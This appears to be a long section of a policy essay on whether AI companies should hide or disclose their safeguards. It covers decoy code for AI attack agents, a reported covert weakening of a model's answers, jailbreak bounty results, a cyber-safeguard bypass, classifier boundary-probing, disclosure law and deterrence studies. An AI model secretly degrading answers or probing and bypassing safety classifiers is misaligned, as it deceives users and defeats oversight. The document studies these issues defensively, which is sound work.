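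RedHerring slowed the programs by less than 1 percent, so users would hardly notice it, but maintainers would have 13.8 percent more source code to look after. The decoys could be a bigger problem for honest security researchers, who would waste time on them just as attackers would. The study didn't test this, but a project that relies on outsiders to report flaws might receive far fewer reports and leave real flaws unfixed for longer. The project could give trusted researchers a list of the decoys, but that wouldn't help a stranger who finds a serious flaw.

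### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried covert weakening in a commercial product, Claude Fable 5. It released the model on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quoted a passage from the card the same day. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with "frontier LLM development", which included building systems to train large language models and designing AI chips.

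Fable 5 openly handed flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to another model. It would keep answering requests about AI development, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, and training a small set of extra weights.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it.

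Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Others objected mainly to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while holding others back. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the limit would hinder medical research that uses AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who took the policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

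By June 10 Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its statement to WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Starting that week, flagged requests would go to the older Opus 4.8 model with a notice each time, and developers would receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction on AI development stayed, though Willison wrote that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

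Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. It wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

An attacker who can see each block can search for the filter's boundary, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests to catch the same people. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it compares only the number of mistakes and not the harm each one does. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 30 users and an equally effective visible one wrongly affects 1,000. If a visible block wastes five minutes of a user's time, the hidden safeguard does less harm overall only if each hidden mistake wastes less than about 2 hours and 45 minutes. Someone who trains a model on deliberately bad advice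 could lose days.

The increase in false positives from making safeguards visible may also have been temporary. Anthropic warned in June that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. By September it counted AI development among the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

### Objections to covert measures, and replies

The most practical objection to hidden safeguards is that users can't report mistakes they can't see. When Anthropic's biology blocks on the same model were too broad, affected users could see them and complain. With a hidden safeguard, the company has to find the mistakes itself. Staff could review a random sample of flagged requests, but they would often have to guess what the user was trying to do, and asking would reveal the safeguard.

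Ready makes a broader point about trust. He trains small models for a travel app, and if Claude gives him bad advice, he can't tell whether Claude made a mistake, his problem has no solution or a hidden restriction applied. Suppose that 5 percent of ordinary answers are bad and that every secretly weakened answer is bad too. If the safeguard affects 0.03 percent of a typical user's requests, as it does across all traffic, the chance that a hidden limit caused a given bad answer is about 0.6 percent. But if it flags 10 percent of one developer's requests, the chance for that developer is about 69 percent. The low average therefore does little to reassure people who work near the boundary, especially if they don't know where it is.

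Like an unlabeled fallback, a hidden limit can distort research that compares AI models, because researchers would mistake weakened answers for the model's best. A company could exempt researchers it has verified, but only those who know about the limit would think to apply.

Covert measures also conflict with what AI companies say about honesty. Claude's constitution, for instance, requires Claude to be open when it isn't helping. A company might reply that attackers have no right to truthful help, and that most people accept undercover police and decoy computers. That argument works best for a decoy that only an intruder would touch, but a false answer goes to anyone the classifier flags, including customers who asked in good faith. Saying that a separate program wrote the false answer is also a weak defense, because the user still believes it came from the model.

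In the Fable 5 case, the hidden limit also protected Anthropic from competitors. Even if the company's motive was entirely safety, outsiders could not check that it applied the limit only where safety required it. An independent auditor could partly address this objection by examining a sample of affected requests, without showing attackers where the boundary is.

A final objection is that hidden limits may mislead ordinary users more than the developers they target. Suppose a model's code normally passes its tests 80 percent of the time, but only 60 percent when the safeguard is active. A well-funded laboratory that suspects a limit could send about 80 requests that might trigger it and 80 similar ones that shouldn't, which would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It could also compare the answers with those of a rival model. A student with one bad answer can do neither.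 The developers Anthropic most wanted to slow down were therefore probably among those best able to discover the hidden limits.

### Announcing deception without saying when

A company might try to answer the honesty objection by disclosing that it sometimes deceives attackers, while keeping the individual cases secret. Whether this preserves the benefit of deception depends largely on how hard it is for an attacker who knows this to check the responses.

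Zhang and colleagues tested this with one of their five models, Qwen3.8-Flash. They told the agent that the program might contain decoys and explained what a decoy was, but not how to recognize one. The agent spent less effort on decoys than it had without the notice, but they still accounted for about 30 percent of the text it generated. It confirmed 37.2 percent fewer real flaws than an agent that received the same notice but searched a program without decoys. Without the notice, decoys had reduced the number of real flaws this model confirmed by 60.4 percent.

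The notice also reduced the number of flaws found in programs that had no decoys, apparently because it made the agent doubt real flaws. The 37.2 percent figure doesn't include this effect. A defender could announce decoys that don't exist, but attackers would stop believing the announcements if they never found any. In the Tularosa study of professional human attackers, too, a statement about deception worked best alongside real decoys.

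RedHerring still partly works when attackers know it uses decoys, because knowing that decoys exist doesn't make them easier to rule out. An agent can either spend time on them or skip everything that looks similar and miss real flaws. An attacker who also knew how RedHerring builds its decoys might do better than the agent in the test.

False successes are less effective when an attacker can check them easily. In the earlier invented example, only about 6 percent of apparent successes are real, so an attacker who knows this has to check 16 on average to find a real one. That is a small nuisance if each check means running a program for a few seconds, but it could make the attacker give up if each check takes a month in a laboratory. A legitimate biologist who receives a false answer faces the same month of work. Disclosed deception therefore works best in the fields where it can most harm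 people the classifier has wrongly flagged.

| Measure | What an informed attacker can do | Cost to the attacker | Evidence when attackers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success (ProAct) | Test every apparent success and keep trying | Low for software, high for biology | None from the ProAct tests |
| Decoy conversation (HoneyTrap) | Leave when replies become vague | A few wasted turns | None on attackers told about the decoys |
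| Decoy code (RedHerring) | Skip suspicious code or study older versions | Missed flaws or extra research | 37.2 percent fewer flaws confirmed, for one model |
| Covert weakening (Fable 5) | Compare answers across topics or models | About 160 requests in the invented example | Anthropic withdrew it before any public test |

Fable 5 is an example of how disclosure can hurt a company. Anthropic had announced the practice in its system card without telling users when it applied, which Ready and others objected to. If a company tells every customer that some answers may be deliberately bad, they all have reason to doubt the answers they get.

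A company could reassure more people with a narrower promise, stating that it sends false answers only to accounts that human reviewers have confirmed as malicious and letting an auditor check a sample of those cases. Other customers would then have good reason to trust the answers they receive, while attackers couldn't be sure whether reviewers had identified their accounts. Deceiving attackers may also keep them where the company can watch them, whereas a ban would show them that they need new accounts. This approach can't stop the first attempts from a new account, and it works only if reviewers almost never make mistakes.

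## Publishing descriptions of safeguards

AI companies describe their protections in launch posts, help pages and system cards, which anyone planning a jailbreak can study before sending a request. Customers, researchers and officials need the same documents to judge whether the protections work. Publishing a description is harder to undo than wording a refusal badly, because the company can quickly change the refusals its system gives but can't take back details that people have already read.

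### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The usual modern version is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A system can rely on a secret key because its owner can easily replace the key if it leaks. Replacing a leaked design would mean new equipment or software for every user.

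This principle is hard to apply to a safety classifier. A good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key, however often people use it. A classifier's closest equivalent to a key is the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows, and every response reveals a little of that boundary. The company also can't replace the boundary with a random new one, as it could with a key, because a random boundary would let dangerous requests through.

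The reasoning behind the principle still helps a company decide which secrets to rely on. A company can change the score at which a classifier blocks a request much faster than it can retrain the classifier, and it can retrain the classifier faster than it can redesign the whole system. It can therefore rely on a secret threshold, which it can change quickly if attackers learn it. If its protection would fail once attackers learned that it checks outputs as well as inputs, it is relying on a secret that it can't replace quickly.

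### Swire's model

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. He was trying to work out when the computer security maxim "there is no security through obscurity" is right and when the military warning "loose lips sink ships" is.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
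| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: disclose |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh one against the other |

Shostack (2004) points out in *Swire on Disclosure* that the model ranks these effects as high or low, without numbers. The model mainly helps a company ask the right questions about each fact it might publish.

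An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains what determines how much disclosure helps attackers. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each and don't share what they learn. The defender can restore some of the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones.

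One of Swire's examples shows how much a defense depends on what attackers lose when they fail. A program has twelve ways in, and eleven lead to a trap that permanently disables that copy of the program. An attacker with only one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of getting through. An attacker with plenty of copies can try the paths in turn and needs 6.5 tries on average. Moving the open path after every try would raise that average only to 12, so constantly changing a defense doesn't achieve much if attackers lose almost nothing with each failure.

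### Applying the model to AI classifiers

Attackers can make many attempts against a classifier. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that in February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about a week, an average of nearly 900 each. Four teams earned $55,000 for jailbreaks. The participants had permission and didn't have to worry about losing their accounts, so a real attacker might manage fewer attempts.

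Attackers can learn from a classifier that blocks a request immediately because they see the result, as they would with a hidden pit. Monitoring after the conversation is more like a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing. Swire found that secrecy helps a defender most with surveillance. In a comment on Shostack's blog, he agreed that for other defenses it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn.

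One person can post a jailbreak that thousands of others then copy. Swire compares this with video games, where players publish a new game's secrets almost as soon as it comes out.

**Changes to the defense.** An AI company that runs its own model has an advantage over most software makers when it repairs a weakness. A software maker has to tell millions of users to install the repair, and attackers read the same notice. The AI company can replace a classifier once for everybody, so it has less reason to publish a weakness before repairing it. It loses this advantage if it releases the model's weights, because it can't update the copies people have downloaded.

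The value of keeping a weakness secret depends on how soon the company repairs it. Suppose other attackers have a 2 percent chance each day of finding it on their own. If the repair takes 18 days, the chance that they find it first is $1 - 0.98^{18}$, or about 30 percent. If the repair takes 180 days, the chance is 97 percent, so secrecy mainly keeps customers from learning about the weakness.

**Outside repair.** Volunteers who find a flaw in open-source software can often fix it themselves. Outsiders can't retrain a company's classifier, but they can find weaknesses and point out mistakes. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in the summer of 2026, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Such help requires showing the rules to some outsiders, though not to everyone. Rival developers may also need to hear about a jailbreak, because it might work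 on their models too.

A company that hosts its model therefore gains little by keeping the general design of its safeguards secret. It gains more by hiding a weakness it hasn't fixed yet, provided it fixes the weakness quickly. Secrecy about how monitoring works can stay useful for much longer.

### What to publish, and for whom

The table applies these factors to seven kinds of information. The recommendations assume a hosted model that could help someone do serious harm.

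| Information | Value to attackers | Value to others | Recommended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Very low, because the first block reveals it | High | Public |
| Domains covered | Low, unless the list exposes a gap | High, especially for specialists | Public, with detailed examples for customers |
| Architecture | Low for an outline, moderate for details | Moderate | Outline for the public, details for outside testers |
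| Test results | Low for overall figures, high for a breakdown by weakness | High | Overall and worst results for the public, the breakdown for testers and government |
| Thresholds | High if attackers can also see scores | Low | Outside testers and government |
| Known weaknesses | High until repaired | High for anyone who can help repair them | Testers, government and affected developers, then the public after the repair |
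| Monitoring and bans | Low for their existence, high for the methods | High for penalties and appeals | Existence and penalties for the public, warning procedures for customers, methods for testers and government |

If a company lists every area its safeguards cover, attackers will notice what is missing from the list, which can expose a gap. The company can reduce this problem by describing some safeguards only in general terms, as long as the descriptions are true.

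Details of a safeguard's architecture help attackers most when they let them practice on another system. In FAR.AI's tests of layered safeguards, a third of attacks prepared on a different system still worked. An attacker who knew which publicly available model a company had adapted into its classifier could probably build a closer imitation. Outside testers need this information to look for the same weakness, but customers rarely need it.

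Publishing test results requires a compromise, because an average can hide a weak point and a full breakdown shows attackers where it is. Suppose attacks succeed 3 percent of the time in nine areas and 23 percent in a tenth. The 5 percent average is accurate but would give the public too much confidence. If the company publishes the whole breakdown, an attacker with no preference among the areas will choose the tenth and need about four tries on average to succeed. If it publishes only the average and the worst figure, without naming the area, that attacker knows a weak point exists but needs about 20 tries when picking an area at random each time. Lazear's advice to publicize the amount of protection and hide its location leads to a similar policy.

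Some facts that are harmless separately can help an attacker who combines them. Knowing that a threshold is 0.7 doesn't help an attacker who sees no scores, but it helps a lot if every response comes with a score. One person should therefore read the help pages, developer documentation and safety reports together before the company adds to any of them.

### What Anthropic published in mid-2026

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around its cyber safeguards. The US government responded to their report with export controls on June 12. The controls restricted foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave the company's account of these events and its changes to the safeguards.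 A more detailed post followed in July and an update on biology in August.

| What Anthropic described | What it tells an attacker | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The safety margin | Many blocked requests are harmless, so getting one through may gain nothing | The margin's width and exact position |
| Four categories of cyber work | Which tasks the classifiers should block, and which legitimate work an attacker could imitate | How often the classifiers make mistakes in each category |
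| Blocked areas of biology | Virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a less capable model | The full rules for telling these from ordinary questions |
| A repaired bypass | Asking for software flaws in a certain way used to work, and now fails over 99 percent of the time | The wording, and how the new classifier recognizes it |
| A severity scale for jailbreaks | Which jailbreaks the company would treat as most urgent | The scores of any reports still under review |
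| A reporting program | Researchers may report the attacker's technique, and Anthropic may then block it | The techniques they have reported |

The list of cyber tasks helps legitimate users more than attackers. An attacker gains little from reading that Anthropic intends to block ransomware. A security team, however, learns that the classifiers should allow log analysis and incident response but block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Anthropic also explains that it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but is more willing to allow searches that those models could do just as well.

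Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams, game cheating or solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, without saying which are which. This leaves honest users slightly less informed, but it avoids giving attackers a list of unprotected tasks.

Anthropic's account of the bypass may discourage some attackers by making the bypass seem less valuable. Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Someone who believes this has little reason to look for the same bypass in Fable 5. Anthropic also admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which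 affected customers would have discovered anyway.

The severity scale is still a draft. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding with no real effect on risk, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
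- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

A score of zero for capability gain ends the calculation at CJS-0. In other cases, staff can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if nothing else could find the flaw. Today it would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

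Two of the questions resemble Swire's. Capability gain measures whether the help is already in the public domain, and discoverability depends on whether attackers share the technique. Publishing a jailbreak, unlike reporting it confidentially, can therefore raise its severity score. A researcher who thinks a company is responding too slowly could make the problem more urgent by publishing it, which reporting programs are supposed to discourage. A deadline for each severity level, after which the researcher may publish, would reduce that temptation.

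The posts don't give an overall success rate against skilled attackers, which is the figure an outsider would most want. The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, and the 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks doesn't show how many mistakes remain.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of cyber jailbreak requests in testing. An attacker can infer that the model's own refusals miss about 1 test request in 12, but not which one, and other layers may still catch it. OpenAI also reveals that it applies stricter refusals to riskier accounts, which shows attackers that they benefit from looking like ordinary customers. Anthropic's lists of tasks and OpenAI's test figure provide different information, and a good public description would include both.

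### What the law requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for companies whose models pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof. California's SB 53 is a statute with civil penalties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

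| | EU Code, safety and security chapter | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| What the public gets | Summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports, as necessary | A report on each new model and, from large developers, a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
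| What government gets | The full framework and model reports | Reports of critical safety incidents and, from large developers, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Permitted redactions | In the government's copy of a model report, only what national security law requires | In published documents, what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |

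The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, gets far more information than the public. Samwald and colleagues require each model report to describe every safety measure and its limitations, and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must normally submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company must also report the causes, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed.

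California relies more on what companies tell the public. Large developers must publish their approach to reducing catastrophic risks and to using outside parties to assess their safeguards. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous, which are different from the score at which a classifier blocks a request. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures, so a vague description may be enough.

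SB 53 requires a company to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. A useful notice might read, "We have removed the score at which our biology classifier blocks a request, because attackers could use it to measure their progress." Readers would then know what kind of fact is missing and could judge the reason for removing it.

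AGORA's text also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because a lie can now bring a penalty, some descriptions of safeguards are less like what game theorists call cheap talk, and developers have less room to bluff. A company that said humans review every dangerous biology request, but reviewed only a tenth of them, could be breaking the law. A true statement that it may review any such request avoids this problem and can still deter attackers.

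Companies should check the current wording before relying on any of these clauses. Public.Law's version of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the redaction rule, was updated on January 1, 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

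### The case for openness and the case for redaction

The best argument for openness is that outsiders find problems a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the bypass in Fable 5 within days of its release. Openness may also deter people who would otherwise assume nobody is watching. And it lets customers, journalists and courts compare a company's promises with its conduct, which matters even when it doesn't strengthen the safeguards.

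Supporters of redaction can reply that most of these benefits don't require publishing every detail. A journalist can hold a company to a published failure rate without knowing which requests got through, which is the information that helps attackers most. Anthropic defended its hidden limit on AI development work by arguing that attackers can probe visible safeguards.

Swire concludes that secrecy suits a military organization because it can identify its own defenders and order them to make repairs. Disclosure helps more when there are many independent users and no way to inform only the friendly ones. An AI company is somewhere in between. It can verify a few hundred testers and share details with them privately, but it can't identify every teacher, security worker or rival developer who might need the information. This favors publishing a description of what the safeguards do and sharing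 their weaknesses confidentially.

But the company itself usually decides which details are dangerous to disclose. In his 2001 draft, Swire argues that companies with monopoly power will probably hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have similar incentives. His later paper *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes secrecy that protects security from secrecy that protects a company against competitors. SB 53 permits both, since its grounds for redaction include trade secrets. A company should therefore state the ground for each redaction. Embarrassment isn't a valid ground, so the company should publish a poor test result unless it would show attackers which weaknesses to target.

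### How an outsider can vouch for what stays secret

An outside reviewer can read the redacted material, test the safeguards and publish a conclusion without publishing the details. Anthropic did something close to this in June, when it reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center is more independent than Anthropic, but the public got its conclusion through Anthropic, with no figures and no description of the tests.

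Publishing a measured attack success rate would help if readers also knew its limits. Suppose a reviewer picks 300 attacks at random from a large collection and none succeeds. The reviewer can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the attacks in that collection would work, because a 1 percent success rate would produce 300 straight failures only about 5 percent of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This result doesn't cover new attacks invented later. Reviewers also need time to adapt their attacks and access to the details that the company keeps from the public. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one way to do this early, by inviting researchers to attack classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed publicly.

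The reviewer must also be free to publish unfavorable findings. The EU Code lets outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within existing confidentiality obligations, and requires companies to explain why they chose a particular evaluator. A company that can veto conclusions will tend to release only favorable ones, so readers should learn very little from a favorable review it releases.

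The reviewer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full document so that the company can't change the secret part later without detection. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone with the full text can compute, but it reveals practically nothing about a long report. If a court or regulator later obtains the unredacted version, it can recompute the code to confirm that the reviewer read the same document.

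The reviewer's public statement should then cover at least:

- which version of the safeguards they tested, and when
- who chose the attacks, how many there were and how many succeeded
- whether they read every redacted passage, and whether each one met the stated ground for secrecy
- who paid for the review, and whether the company could block or edit the statement.

The date of a review matters because companies change their safeguards often. Anthropic retrained its cyber classifier within three weeks of launching Fable 5 and its biology classifier about five weeks after that. A review of the launch version would have been out of date by the end of June, so the company should say publicly when a change is large enough to need a new review.

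## Testing whether disclosure deters attackers or helps them

After seeing a warning, a refusal or a help page, an attacker may give up, move to another target, carry on unchanged, or learn something and improve. An outside reviewer can measure how often a safeguard stops attacks, but can't tell from that rate how attackers react to what the company tells them. These reactions can also look alike in the company's own records. A move to another target may protect the company without preventing any harm.

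| What attackers do | What the company sees | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | Fewer attempts | No matching rise on new accounts, in other harmful tasks or at other AI companies |
| Move elsewhere | Fewer attempts at the protected task | A rise on new accounts, in other tasks or at other companies soon afterwards |
| Carry on unchanged | As many attempts as before, with the same success rate | The same behavior among people who saw a different message |
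| Learn and improve | Fewer attempts per success, and perhaps fewer detected attempts | A check of the traffic that the safeguards let through |

### Warning banners on attacked computers

The field experiments closest to an AI warning used computers that researchers had set up for intruders to break into. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programs, reviews three randomized trials that David Maimon and colleagues ran at American universities. Once an intruder had tried enough passwords, the computer let them in and randomly either showed a warning or didn't. Intruders could then use the computer for 30 days.

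| Trial | Computers entered | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to May 2011 | 86 | Legal notice mentioning monitoring and criminal penalties | Shorter visits, but no fewer of them, and no more that ended within five seconds |
| October 2011 to April 2012 | 502 | The same notice | No significant change in whether intruders looked through files or changed file permissions |
| April to November 2013 | 660 | Two sentences about continuous surveillance | No significant change in whether intruders typed commands or came back |

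Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, reported that a warning banner shortened attackers' visits. START, a research consortium that helped fund the work, announced in *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers* that the banner increased the chance of an earlier exit by more than 20 percent. CrimeSolutions reviewed all three trials and rated the banners "Ineffective", apart from the small effect on the length of visits.

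Maimon argues that an intruder who stays five minutes instead of ten does less damage. That may be true, but the intruder could also have left to attack a different machine or done the same work faster. The researchers recorded only what happened on their own computers, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, the 2017 paper on the second trial, reports that the banner reduced harmful commands from intruders who lacked administrator rights but not from those who had them. Only 138 of the 553 recorded incidents involved intruders without these rights, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

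Warnings that reach people earlier have a better record. CrimeSolutions gives an "Effective" rating to a program that warned people about to enter websites with borderline sexual material. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search ads telling young men who looked for website-attack services that such attacks are illegal. A researcher quoted by the University of Cambridge said the ads appeared to cut the number of newcomers dramatically but might not work on people already involved. The agency didn't randomize who saw the ads, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. It still suggests that an AI company should test warnings on a user's first suspicious request separately from warnings to persistent attackers.

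The banner trials have other limits as evidence about AI misuse. The banners contained nothing that could help an intruder improve, and no legitimate users saw them. In the 2013 trial, nobody typed a command in more than half of the 2,942 visits, and some of those visitors may have been programs that never read the banner. An AI attacker might read the banner but leave because it recognized the experiment, not because of the warning. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified decoy computers 97 percent of the time when its instructions listed clues, and 19 percent of the time without them.

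### Speed checks that police announce in advance

In a "Blitzmarathon", German police check speeds in far more places than usual, normally for one day, and publish the date and locations beforehand. *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety* (Bauernschuster and Rekers, 2022) uses accident records to study seven of these days between 2012 and 2014. Different states took part on different dates, which made it possible to compare accidents across places as well as over time. The average county had about 24 temporary speed traps on a Blitzmarathon day and about 6 on an ordinary day.

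Accidents fell by 7.5 percent and slight injuries by 8.5 percent. The effect disappeared when the day ended, except in Bavaria, where the police twice continued for another week and the effect lasted that week. Accidents didn't fall on freeways without speed limits, which suggests that drivers were avoiding fines rather than responding to the campaign's safety information.

Bauernschuster and Rekers also looked for displacement and found no systematic switch to public transport. Average speeds fell at road sensors that the police don't use for fines, so drivers weren't just braking at the published locations. But they couldn't separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of seeing more speed traps, so their results don't show that an announcement works without extra enforcement.

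The number of drivers caught would have been a misleading measure, because it depends on where the police check. ETSC's *Enforcement marathon yields increase in German speeders* (2014) reports 93,000 violations in that year's nationwide operation, 10,000 more than the year before, although the police used 2,000 fewer officers and checked about as many cars. Such counts do show that some people speed even where checks have been announced. Bavarian police caught 10,821 speeders in 24 hours at locations they had already published, according to the state government's *Bayerische Blitzmarathon-Bilanz 2019* (2019).

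Speeding should be easier to deter than AI misuse, even apart from its heavier penalties. A driver who slows down loses only a few minutes, while an attacker who stops gives up everything the attack would have gained. Drivers also can't use the announcement to avoid detection on every road, but a jailbreaker may be able to use what a refusal reveals in later attacks.

### Hidden car trackers and displaced theft

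Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the police can activate if the car is stolen. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) examines car theft in American cities where Lojack went on sale. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (NBER, 1997), a summary of their working paper, estimates one fewer theft a year for every three devices installed in central cities. Lojack owners got less than 10 percent of the total benefit, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid.

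A small number of trackers can have a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about the study, gives the example of a workshop that dismantles 50 stolen cars a year. If 3 percent of cars have a tracker, the chance that the workshop receives at least one is $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78 percent. If reviewers checked a random 3 percent of AI sessions, an attacker who opened 50 would have the same chance of having at least one checked.

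The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain models in four states and advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the theft risk for these cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the program, so thieves replaced 18 percent of the thefts that the trackers prevented. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), had concluded that thieves replaced most of the prevented thefts, which shows that estimates of displacement depend heavily on the method.

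Displacement can also spoil the comparison group. If Gonzalez-Navarro had compared the change in thefts between the two sets of states, he would have found a difference of 119 + 22 = 141, although thefts fell by only 119 − 22 = 97 overall. He avoided this error by comparing each group with its own past. An AI company that warns half its accounts has the same problem if attackers switch to the unwarned ones.

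Visible protection can reduce crime without pushing it next door. After a terrorist attack in 1994, police in Buenos Aires guarded every Jewish institution around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply where the guards stood and didn't change appreciably outside that narrow area. Protection that covers nearly every target also leaves thieves fewer alternatives. *The engine immobilizer* estimates that an anti-theft device required in all new EU cars from 1998 halved the risk of theft in the Netherlands, even after counting thefts displaced to older cars.

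For an AI company, the American results support announcing that reviewers check some sessions in every area while keeping secret which sessions they check. But car thieves risked a much heavier penalty than a closed account. A tracker could lead police to the thief and the workshop, and arrests were three times as common for stolen cars with trackers as for other stolen cars. The tracker also stays silent until someone reports a theft, so thieves can't probe for it the way attackers can probe a classifier.

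### Testing a message before release

An AI company can test whether a refusal message helps attackers before any real attacker reads it. It can't test deterrence in the same way, because hired testers and attack programs have instructions to attack and won't give up as a real attacker might. The test should work as follows:

1. **Hold the blocking decision fixed.** Both versions of the service need the same models, classifiers, thresholds and account penalties, and only the message should differ. The rule stays the same, but the two versions will still block different requests, because attackers who read different messages send different requests. A third version with a neutral message as long as the proposed one would show whether the content matters or just the presence of more text.
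2. **Use an attacker that reads every message.** The attacker should remember earlier attempts and see everything a real customer sees, including delays and charges, but nothing more. In tests by Man and colleagues, untrained explanations raised attack success by 9 points when the attacker read them, but by only 1.5 points in a separate set of attacks that never changed. A test with prewritten attacks would have missed most of the problem.
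3. **Run matched legitimate tasks.** Each harmful task needs a harmless partner that the same filter might block, such as a lesson on drug-resistant flu. Some of the legitimate users should be people, since software may retry a request that a teacher would abandon.
4. **Grade results without relying on the attacker.** Man and colleagues checked what had actually changed in the software environment and counted harm even if the agent later reversed it. For chat answers, experts can grade how much an answer helps without knowing which message the attacker saw.
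5. **Set the limits first.** Before seeing any results, the company should write down the largest rise in attack success it would accept and the smallest benefit to users that would justify it.

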